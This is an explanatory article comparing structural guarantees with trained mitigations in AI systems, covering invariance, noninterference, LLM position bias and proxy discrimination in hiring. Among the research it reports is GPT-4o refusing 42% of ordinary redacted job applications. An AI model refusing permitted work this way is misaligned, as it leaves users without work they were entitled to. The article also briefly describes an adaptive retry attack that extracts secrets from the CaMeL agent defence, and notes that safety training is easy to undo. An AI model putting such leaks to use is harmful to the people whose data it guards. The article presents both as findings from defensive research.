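# Can built-in constraints make some AI misbehaviors impossible, and how does that compare with training them away?

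## What does it mean for a misbehavior to be structurally impossible?

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights step by step until the model's outputs on example data come close to what its developers want. Unwanted behavior often remains after training. A model may treat people differently based on race, repeat private records from its training data, or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads. Developers usually respond with further training or with instructions to the model, then test whether the behavior is gone. A change like this, which alters learned behavior and relies on testing to check that it worked, is a trained mitigation.

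A system's design can rule out some misbehaviors. A model cannot use or reveal information it never receives, and it cannot reveal information it has no path to pass on. A property that follows from a system's design, and holds whatever weights training produces, is a structural guarantee. Computer security researchers have worked with such guarantees since at least the early 1980s, and the same idea now appears in work on fairness, privacy and the safety of language models.

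### A loan model built in two ways

Suppose a bank wants a model to score loan applications. Each application lists the applicant's income, debts, postal area and group. "Group" can stand for any protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that the decision should not depend on.

One developer leaves the group entry in the input and trains the model to ignore it. The developer copies each application, switches the group entry in the copy, and penalizes the model whenever the two versions get different scores. After enough rounds, the two versions of each training example get almost the same score. Another developer deletes the group entry before the application reaches the model.

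The two models may well give the same scores in ordinary use. But the model without the entry ignores it under every possible setting of the weights, including before training, after a botched training run, and after someone retrains the model on new data. An engineer can establish this by reading the code, without running the model. The penalized model may ignore the entry under its current weights, but it would use the entry under other weights, and the evidence that training has worked comes from trying applications and looking at the scores.

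Something that is true in one setting can also stop being true when the setting changes. In 2025, researchers used the term *elasticity* for language models' tendency to revert toward what they learned in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes their finding that the effects of later safety training are disproportionately easy to undo compared with those of pre-training.

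Testing can sometimes show that a model with a given set of weights never misbehaves, but only if testers can try every possible input. If an application consisted of 20 yes-or-no entries, only about a million different applications would exist, and a tester could try them all. With 60 such entries, there would be more than a billion billion. A model that reads free text also has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to sample.

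### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the tester draws 10,000 applications at random, switches the group entry in each, and never sees the decision change. Let p be the unknown probability that a random application would show a change. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^10,000. If p is tiny, a clean record is what one would expect. The tester looks for the largest p at which such a record would still turn up one time in twenty, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

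p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered the side effect of interest. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

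The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure probability, a relation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models in deployment. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the bank should expect 300 failures in a million decisions. The clean record is compatible with that rate, though the true number may be zero. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, since a tester who counts even a slight change of score will find more failures than one who counts only changed decisions.

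Testers can use a small sample to forecast rare failures, not just count the ones they observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to draw a harmful output from a language model. This probability is often small but above zero, even for queries the model almost always refuses. The largest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so a developer can extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a large deployment. When the team used 900 queries to forecast risks at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a behavior that must never occur.

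Both the simple bound and the forecasts depend on later inputs resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the attackers they simulate do not adapt to the model's answers. If the bank opens a branch in a new region, the applications there come from a different distribution, so the figure of 3 in 10,000 no longer applies to them.

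The same dependence shows up in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. To estimate whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, evaluators may start it at each step separately and record whether it gets through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude when every test fails. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests at each step. The evaluators want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the paper's analytic bound supports this claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support the claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never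 higher in deployment, whatever has happened before, than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting point. The authors call this the transport assumption and note that the audit does not test it.

The bound applies to random applications, not to ones an adversary chooses. Suppose the penalized loan model responds to the group entry only for one combination of income, debts and postal area, so rare that 10,000 random applications never contain it. Anyone who discovers the combination can submit it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time. The model without the group entry has no such combination. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a similar theoretical result for language models, that alignment methods which weaken a bad behavior without removing it cannot guarantee safety against adversarial prompts.

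### Functional invariance and statistical independence

By deleting the entry the bank gets functional invariance: the output stays the same when a specified part of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. In symbols, a function f is invariant if

f(g·x) = f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in a chosen set. This is the form in which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Geometric GNNs for 3D Atomic Systems* (2023), an introduction to neural networks for atomic structures, gives the definition. In the loan case x is an application, and the set contains just two transformations, one that switches the group entry and one that does nothing. The inputs that one can reach from x in this way form its orbit, here a pair of applications, and an invariant function has a single value on the whole orbit. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a face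 recognizer that gives the same output for every orientation of one face. A function without any such property is unconstrained, and its output may change in unknown ways under the transformation. The penalized loan model is an unconstrained function that training has pushed close to invariance.

Statistical independence is a different property, which concerns a population of applicants rather than a single application. The decision is independent of group if it has the same distribution in every group, so knowing the decision reveals nothing about group membership. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give this as P(C | A) = P(C) for every value of A, where C is the decision and A is the sensitive attribute. Fairness researchers also call it demographic parity.

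Neither property implies the other. Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The town has two postal areas, North and South, and 80% of group A live in North while 80% of group B live in South. The bank considers an area rule, which approves everyone in North, and a matching rule, which approves everyone who lives in the area where most of their group lives.

| Group | Area | Share of all applicants | Area rule | Matching rule |
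|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 40% | approve | approve |
| A | South | 10% | refuse | refuse |
| B | North | 10% | approve | refuse |
| B | South | 40% | refuse | approve |

The area rule is functionally invariant because it doesn't use the group entry. Yet it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so its decisions are far from independent of group. The matching rule approves 80% of each group, so its decisions are independent of group, but changing the group entry on any application while keeping the area the same flips the decision. No bank would adopt the matching rule, but a lender that approves the top 30% of each group behaves similarly. Its approval rates are equal, and some applicants near the cutoff would get a different decision if their group entry were different.

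The two properties differ because of the other inputs. If area and every other permitted entry were independent of group, an invariant rule would also give independent decisions. In practice, some permitted input is often a proxy, meaning that the forbidden attribute can be partly or wholly inferred from it. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, illustrates this with a simulated dataset in which ZIP code is correlated with race.

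The distinction is easy to lose because researchers use the word "invariance" for both properties. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes fairness, privacy and robustness as stability under specified changes. Under fairness, it includes both demographic parity and the requirement that a recommendation letter keep its meaning when "he" becomes "she" in the prompt. The area rule would pass a test like the pronoun swap but fail demographic parity, so a report that a model is "invariant to group" is hard to interpret without knowing which property was tested.

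### How much a permitted input can reveal

Mutual information measures the degrees between full independence and full disclosure. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent.

In the example, group is a fair coin toss and carries one bit of uncertainty. Once the bank knows the postal area, it can guess the group and be right 80% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

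0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

Area therefore carries about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about group.

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. Let G be the group, Z the area, and S a score that a model computes from Z alone, perhaps with some random noise that has nothing to do with G. Then

I(G; S) ≤ I(G; Z),

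where I stands for mutual information. No score that the bank computes from area alone can carry more than 0.28 bits about group. The limit holds for a simple rule and for a network with a trillion weights, and also for a developer who is deliberately trying to recover the group, so it is a structural guarantee in the full sense. Computation can lose information, however. The area rule passes on all 0.28 bits. A score that reports the wrong area 10% of the time, at random, passes on about 0.17, and a constant score passes on nothing.

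The ceiling depends on all the model's inputs. If the bank adds a second entry that also matches group 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of area, the two together carry about 0.46 bits of information about group. A developer using the inequality must therefore know or bound how much information all the inputs carry jointly.

### Noninterference

Computer security has its own version of functional invariance. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to state precisely that information does not flow where it should not. They model a computer system as a machine with states that takes commands from users and gives them outputs. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

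Noninterference is the property that changing a secret or untrusted input changes nothing at a protected output. The formal test, for a protected group of users and another group, compares two runs of a machine. The first run uses a sequence of commands from any users, and the second uses the same sequence with the other group's commands removed. If a protected user sees exactly the same output at the end of both runs, for every possible sequence, the other group does not interfere. The definition can protect secrets, when the removed commands come from people with access to confidential files, or protect a system from tampering, when they come from people nobody trusts. A loan model that ignores the group entry satisfies noninterference with respect to that entry.

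Goguen and Meseguer said explicitly that their approach does not address users inferring unauthorized information from information they are allowed to have. This limit also matters for the loan model, where an observer who works out an applicant's group from the postal area does not violate a noninterference policy that covers only the group entry.

Language models complicate the definition because their outputs are partly random, so two runs can differ even when no secret has changed. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore compares probability distributions over outputs. Like most work in the field, it also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, which can leak a little information.

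### Kinds of constraint, and what to ask of them

Designers have several ways to obtain guarantees of this type:

- Invariance: the network's arithmetic gives the same output for every allowed transformation of an input, as in the constructions of *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), which provably respect a chosen symmetry.
- Restricted input: the system never receives the information, as when the bank deletes the group entry.
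- Bottleneck: all information on its way to the output must pass through a point of limited capacity or content.
- Bounded influence of data: the training procedure limits how much any one record can affect the resulting model, which is the idea behind differential privacy.
- Isolation of parts: separate components handle separate data, and the designer blocks or controls the channels between them.

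For any of these, it helps to ask what property the proof establishes, at which system boundary it holds, and under what assumptions.

In the loan model, a proof of functional invariance is no evidence that approval rates are equal, so a bank that needs equal rates has proved the wrong property. Mathematics does not help the bank choose which property to prove. Goguen and Meseguer divide security work into four stages: find out what a community of users needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They write that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

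A guarantee also covers only what the designers analyzed. If a loan officer sees the applicant's group on another screen and can override the score, the bank's decision may depend on group even though the model's output does not. Garby and colleagues found a subtler case in CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents by tracking where each piece of data came from. CaMeL's checks run inside an ordinary retry loop that the tracking does not cover. Whether the checks block an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. Because the loop allows repeated attempts, an attacker who adapts each one to the last can extract the whole secret.

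A proof's assumptions are easiest to see when they are written down, as they are for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* reports a proof of a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. A separate seL4 page, *What the Proofs Assume*, lists the proof's assumptions. The hardware must behave as modeled. About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, which the developers say they know is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so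 a program that measures how long an operation takes might still learn something about a secret.

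## How is an invariance built into a network, and does training for it work as well?

The bank in the loan example made its model invariant by deleting an entry, but a developer cannot always do this. For example, when a language model chooses among several options, the prompt has to list them in some order. The developer can still make the choice independent of that order, either by averaging the model's answers over all orders or by changing the network so that its calculations don't use the order.

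### Averaging over every version of an input

Take any model f and a finite list G of transformations, such as all the ways to reorder four options. Define a new model F that runs f on every transformed version of the input and averages the results:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over every g in G.

If someone applies a transformation h from the list before submitting the input, then

F(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x) = F(x).

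The middle step holds because applying h first only reorders the list: as g runs through all of G, so does the combination of g and h. This requires that any two transformations applied in a row amount to one on the list, and that each has a counterpart on the list that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a list a group. The argument doesn't depend on the weights of f, so F is invariant even if f is badly trained.

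Suppose a language model judges two answers, A and B. It prefers A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second. An averaged judge runs the model in both orders and outputs the mean, 0.6. A user who submits the answers in the opposite order triggers the same two runs and also gets 0.6. If B is the better answer, though, the averaged judge is wrong in both orders.

### Layers that cannot register the change

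Averaging leaves the model's internals unchanged but requires extra runs. Designers can also build the network from operations that give the same result for every version of the input. Addition is the simplest, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Deep Sets, a 2017 design by Zaheer and colleagues, runs one small network on each item of a set separately, adds up the outputs, and passes the sum to a second network. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) call Deep Sets the first permutation-invariant architecture for sets.

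Most such designs stack equivariant layers, meaning that reordering a layer's input reorders its output in the same way. A final invariant step, such as a sum, then discards the order. Convolutional networks apply the same idea to shifts of an image, and group-equivariant networks extend it to rotations and reflections.

### Why order affects a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. This average would be the same whatever order the tokens came in, so designers add two things that make word order count. Position encodings mark each token with its place in the text. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the second option in a list can draw on the first but not the reverse.

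Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, identify the mask and the position encoding as the only two operations that bring position into a standard transformer, the usual language-model architecture. In their experiments, the mask generally favored distant text, while the most common position encoding favored nearby text. Removing only one of them can leave a model sensitive to order. Egressy and Stühmer removed the position encodings from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, but kept the mask. On a test of physical common sense, the model was right 74% of the time on average, but only 64% when they picked the worst order for each question.

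### Averaging over orders

In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) took four language models and averaged the probability each model gave an option over every possible order of the options. Accuracy rose for all four models on all seven tests, by between 0.1 and 9.9 points, and the averaged answers no longer depended on order. But the method needs a separate pass through the model for each order, and K options have K! orders, so two options need 2 passes, four need 24, and ten need more than 3.6 million.

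A common shortcut is to average over only the rotations of the submitted list. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each option appears in each position once. But a user who submits ABDC gets a different set of four, and possibly a different answer. The 24 orders fall into six such sets, and averaging within one set removes only the effect of rotation. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, found that a random shuffle changed 60% of the answers that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave on a hard knowledge test. Averaging over rotations and correcting for favored positions reduced this to 31%.

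A program can get exact invariance with much less computation by sorting the options alphabetically before the model receives them. Every submitted order then becomes the same prompt, so the answer cannot depend on the order of submission. This guarantee covers only the order in which the user lists the options, so the model may still favor the first position, which now goes to whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Zhang's method starts from a fixed order, averages over its rotations, re-sorts the options by the result, and repeats. In tests, shuffling the options never changed an answer, and accuracy was about the same as with a single round. With 20 options and 20 rounds, the model must read the list 400 times per question, compared with 20 times for one average over rotations.

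### Changing the attention

PINE, a method from Wang and colleagues, makes a trained model's output independent of the order of the options or documents in its prompt, without retraining. It first lets the documents attend to each other in both directions, while the words within each document keep their normal order. It then computes each document's relevance to the text attending to it, without using positions, and assigns new positions by relevance, with the most relevant document nearest. These positions depend only on content, so if a layer's input does not depend on the submitted order, neither does its output. The first layer's input does not depend on that order, so by induction the final output does not either.

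The team tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. Accuracy rose for eight of nine models over the full benchmark, and for all nine on its reasoning questions, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. When models answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. The team's unoptimized code took about twice as long as ordinary processing for judging and eight times as long with 20 documents. With 10 documents, assigning new positions added only 0.3 points of accuracy over two-way attention alone. The proof depends on that step, but a developer who only wants less bias could skip it.

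Set-LLM changes how a model processes lists and then briefly retrains it. Egressy and Stühmer number the tokens of every option from the same starting point, so no option counts as earlier than another. They also block attention between options. Without this block, nothing would indicate to the model which words belong together. For example, if a prompt lists two people's opinions of Paris and London, swapping "great" and "awful" between the two opinions would leave the same words at the same positions.

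The Set-LLM paper tested the design on five base models and four multiple-choice tests. Set-LLM beat the ordinary fine-tuned model in all 20 combinations when each question's answer choices were in the worst order, and in 18 when the order was random. On a set of school science questions, the ordinary Gemma 2B averaged 56% and fell to 27% in the worst order, while the Set-LLM version scored 65% in every order. The Set-LLM version took 365 seconds to run the test, compared with 358 for the ordinary model and 8,621 for a majority vote over all 24 orders.

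Two practical details can break the guarantee. Labels such as "(1)" and "(2)" put an order back into the text, so they were removed from the prompts. Computers also round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences build up from layer to layer. The tests therefore used 32-bit precision, which is slower than the 16-bit precision used in training, and found no inconsistencies.

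### Training for the same property

The usual alternative to building in invariance is to train the model on questions with their options in many different orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same base model. Decision models pick from a list of options in a single pass, without writing any text, and developers use them to route documents or choose an agent's next tool. For each method, the team measured average accuracy over several orders, and how far accuracy fell when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every tested order. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

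| Method | Average accuracy | Drop in the worst case | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1× |
| Training on new orders, 2 rounds | 68.6% | 9.8 points | 1× |
| Training on new orders, 4 rounds | 67.7% | 9.5 points | 1× |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | about 8× |
| Shortlisting, then averaging over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
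| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Tree attention closely resembles Set-LLM: the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and all options start at the same position. It removed the whole drop without lowering average accuracy, though each training step took about 20% longer. Training on shuffled orders removed less than a tenth of the drop and, on datasets unlike the training data, lowered average accuracy from 59.5% to 57.1% after four rounds.

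The comparison is slightly unfair to training. A control model trained for four rounds with the options in a fixed order had a drop of 14.2 points, so shuffling did help, and overfitting from the repeated data probably hid much of the benefit. Liu and colleagues also did not test stronger methods, such as penalizing inconsistent answers or training on the worst orders.

A guarantee can also be too strict, as the row for reading options without the question shows. This design is just as invariant as tree attention, but it loses more than seven points of accuracy because the model cannot use the question when it reads the options. On questions of the form "which of these is NOT…", it scored 44%, compared with 68% for the base model.

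Liusie and colleagues trained for invariance more directly. They averaged a larger model's answer probabilities over all orders and trained small "student" models to reproduce that average in a single pass. They measured order sensitivity as the average difference between a model's answer probabilities in two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. When comparing summaries, the larger model had a sensitivity of about 0.4 and the students at most 0.07. On reading comprehension, the larger model had a sensitivity of 0.67, and the best student, which also received one answer from the larger model, still had 0.25.

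Trained invariance may also not carry over to other kinds of tasks. FlanT5-11B, a Google model whose training included exam questions, had a sensitivity of 0.10 to 0.21 on multiple-choice tests but about 0.4 when comparing summaries. Liusie and colleagues think that training explains the difference.

In principle, a model could learn exact invariance by first putting the options into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer made of attention layers alone cannot learn this step, even when its input describes the shuffle. Working language models also have other kinds of layers, so the theorem does not rule out their learning this step.

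### When a model learns to ignore too much

A model that rarely changes its answer may have learned which changes are irrelevant, or it may have stopped responding to a whole class of changes, including relevant ones. To tell these apart, a tester needs changes that should alter the answer as well as ones that should not. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, used a problem in which mathematics determines which changes should alter the answer.

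A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges, and here each edge has a number called its weight. The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the vertices with the lowest total weight. A neural network has to label each edge as in the tree or out of it. The correct label is "out" exactly when the edge has the largest weight on some loop. If someone attaches a second graph through a single new edge, no new loop runs through the old edges, so their correct labels stay the same.

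The first test used a graph transformer with no invariance training. It had been trained on 16-vertex graphs and was tested on 64-vertex graphs, before and after another 64-vertex graph was attached. Across three training runs, the model changed at least one of its original labels on 53% to 66% of the graphs it had solved exactly before the attachment. It did about as badly when the added graph was not connected to the original, so the extra vertices alone were enough to disturb it. When the original and added graphs together had only 16 vertices, the rate was below 0.5%.

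They then trained models for invariance and tested them on 16-vertex graphs with a second 16-vertex graph attached. They used two controls in which the correct answer does change. One attaches the second graph through two edges, which creates a loop through old and new edges. They kept only cases where exactly one old edge had to leave the tree. The other control attaches nothing and lowers the weight of an existing edge until it belongs in the tree.

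| | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a label that should have stayed fixed | 2.9% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Responded to the two-edge attachment | 97.6% | 66–79% |
| Responded to the lowered cost | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

The models had become less responsive to attached graphs in general, including ones that mattered. During training, attached graphs had never changed the answer, so ignoring them was a good strategy. Accuracy on unedited graphs stayed almost the same, and a tester who used only the lowered cost as a control would have concluded that invariance training worked without side effects. The two controls differ in other ways too, such as the costs of the edges they use, so the study does not isolate why only one of them revealed the lost responsiveness.

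Dong and Qin also tried a structural fix. They split each graph into blocks, which are the parts that stay connected when any one vertex is removed, and ran the ordinary network on each block separately. Attaching a graph through one edge leaves the old blocks unchanged, so the network gets the same inputs for them and gives the same labels. Wrong changes fell from 2.9% to zero, and the network still responded to 98% of the two-edge attachments. A weaker version kept the graph whole but restricted attention and other global paths, and it left errors on 6% to 8% of the larger graphs. In that version, a vertex that belongs to two blocks can still carry information between them.

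### How much position bias remains

Without special design, large models can still depend on the order of answer options, so the constructions still matter. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at A for every question of a standard knowledge test, then at B, C and D. Without worked examples or written reasoning, the gap in scores between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking models to reason step by step usually narrowed the gap, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Li, Li and colleagues call models that reason at length before answering "nearly immune".

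That finding is about averages. If changing the order makes a model lose as many right answers as it gains, its score is the same in every position. Functional invariance requires each answer to stay the same. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports both measures for a law-school admission test. Shuffling the options did not significantly change any model's average accuracy, but after shuffling, the strongest models gave different answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions and small ones on 25% to 30%. The authors attribute the small models' changes to randomness rather than position.

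Judging seems to be harder than answering questions. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound one when the two were shown in one order but not the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by anywhere from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and only one of three judges that reason before answering was below 0.05. Verdicts that change with the order also tend to be less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where order made no difference, and on 47% to 51%, about chance, where it did.

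### When there is no exact list

Both constructions need an exact list of transformations that leave the right answer unchanged. The four options in a multiple-choice question can be put in 24 orders, and for most questions all 24 mean the same thing, but an option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it moves. For images, the list can't include every rotation if the classifier has to tell a 6 from a 9.

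When an invariance concerns people, developers often have no complete list of transformations to average over. Switching the group entry on an application is an exact transformation, so a developer can average the model's outputs over the two versions. Changing a person's race is harder to define, because a person of another race might also have had a different name, neighborhood, school or work history, and no rule determines which of these to change or what to change them to. Averaging a hiring model's outputs over several names on the same résumé would make the result invariant only to those names.

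## Does hiding a protected attribute from a model stop discrimination?

Even if an employer cannot list every name a candidate might have had, it can delete the candidate's name. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines a decision system as fair in this sense if its data contain no demographic attributes and its predictions make no explicit use of them.

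As with the bank's loan model, deleting the field guarantees functional invariance whatever the model's weights, because two applications that differ only in that field become the same input. The employer doesn't need to retrain the model or even have access to it. But the model can still use other inputs that reveal the same information, and people who can see the deleted field can still use it in later decisions.

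### A hiring experiment in Japan

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting names with telling a model to ignore them. The researchers started with 60 real, anonymized résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had a language model rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They used each résumé to apply for two jobs, one higher-status and one lower-status, such as doctor and nurse. They chose 12 pairs of male and female first names whose endings strongly indicate gender, and gave every candidate the surname Sato.

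Five language models scored each application from 1 to 10 under three conditions: with the name, with the name and an instruction to ignore name and gender, and with the name redacted. Testing every combination of 60 résumés, 2 jobs, 24 names, 5 models and 3 conditions took 43,200 calls.

When the models could see the names, the same résumé scored 0.162 points higher under a female name, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.121 to 0.203. GPT-4o had the largest gap relative to the spread of its scores, and Llama 3.3 70B's gap was too small to distinguish from chance. With the instruction, the overall gap was 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant change. The team tried only one wording, so another might work better.

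In the analysis that tested redaction, it removed 0.135 of the 0.139 points that female names added when visible. This result follows almost entirely from the design, because the filter replaced every name with the same placeholder. The male and female versions became identical, so any remaining difference was random. (Even at the lowest randomness setting, models gave different scores to identical prompts 17% of the time.) The experiment did establish that the filter caught every name and that redaction did not otherwise shift the scores. It could not test whether proxies for gender matter, because the two versions differed only in the name.

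Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter, so the redaction estimate excludes that model. An employer who redacts names has to check that the model still evaluates the applications.

### Cues other than the name

Real applications reveal gender in several places at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, presenting every candidate as a man and as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording, but not in qualifications or career history. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models estimated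 a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

To find out which cues mattered, the team swapped the name lines (name, honorific and pronouns) between the male and female versions of 300 résumés and left the descriptions unchanged. They tested four models in both roles. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. Male name lines raised it detectably in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Deleting the name line would therefore have left a large part of the gap even in those four cases. Wording may account for a smaller share in real résumés, since the team wrote the descriptions to fit stereotypes. A recruiter could also reasonably treat "technical lead" as a qualification.

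The Japanese experiment found an advantage for women, while this one found an advantage for men. Earlier work on models from around 2023 suggests that the direction of the bias can depend on the question asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which grew out of a 2024 thesis, found that models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but that most of them offered her less pay. Asking for reasons or adding a statement about fairness did not consistently reduce the bias. Deletion has an advantage here because it removes a name's effect on the answer, whichever sex that effect favors.

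*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open-weight models on résumés with Indian surnames. It found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between surnames linked to officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The team picked out such cases afterward, and the differences went in both directions, so some of the variation may be chance. But an applicant's score can depend on their name even when the average effect is zero, and deleting the name prevents this, leaving only the model's own randomness.

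### Equal treatment and unequal approval rates

In the town from the loan example, 80% of group A live in North and 80% of group B in South. Suppose a model without the group entry approves 60% of applicants from North and 30% from South, whatever their group. The approval rates by group are then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
- Group B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

Swapping the group label on an application never changes a decision, yet the groups' approval rates differ by 18 points. This gap equals the 60-point difference in the share of each group that lives in North (80% against 20%) multiplied by the 30-point difference between the two areas' approval rates (60% against 30%). It disappears only if the same share of each group lives in North or both areas have the same approval rate.

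Deleting the area as well might not help much. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the protected attribute, from complex ones, where several features are linked to it in combination. Suppose three other entries on the application each indicate the applicant's group correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Someone who goes with the majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time.

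Whether the bank should delete area depends on why area predicts repayment. The same paper cites a definition from the US Federal Reserve under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. If people in North repay more often in each group, perhaps because a large employer there pays steady wages, area is not a proxy by this definition. Deleting it would make the bank's predictions worse, but keeping it would leave the 18-point gap and some legal risk.

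### How much other data reveals

Many kinds of data reveal a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, a combination of features that can reveal a person's gender.

Résumés without names have been a common test. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Language models identified the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and their gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 means no errors. Most of the information about ethnicity came from the list of languages. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost as well when the team removed all the other markers, but its score fell to 0.130 when they removed the languages too.

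An employer could respond by deleting the languages as well. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 620 versions of Australian résumés, listing only English in each and varying a paragraph about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% depending on the model. The cues are spread through ordinary sentences rather than held in a separate field, so a program would have to delete the whole paragraph to remove them.

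Dialect is just as hard to remove, because writers who never mention their race can still reveal it through their grammar. In a 2024 study that Keita and colleagues cite, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models of the time suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

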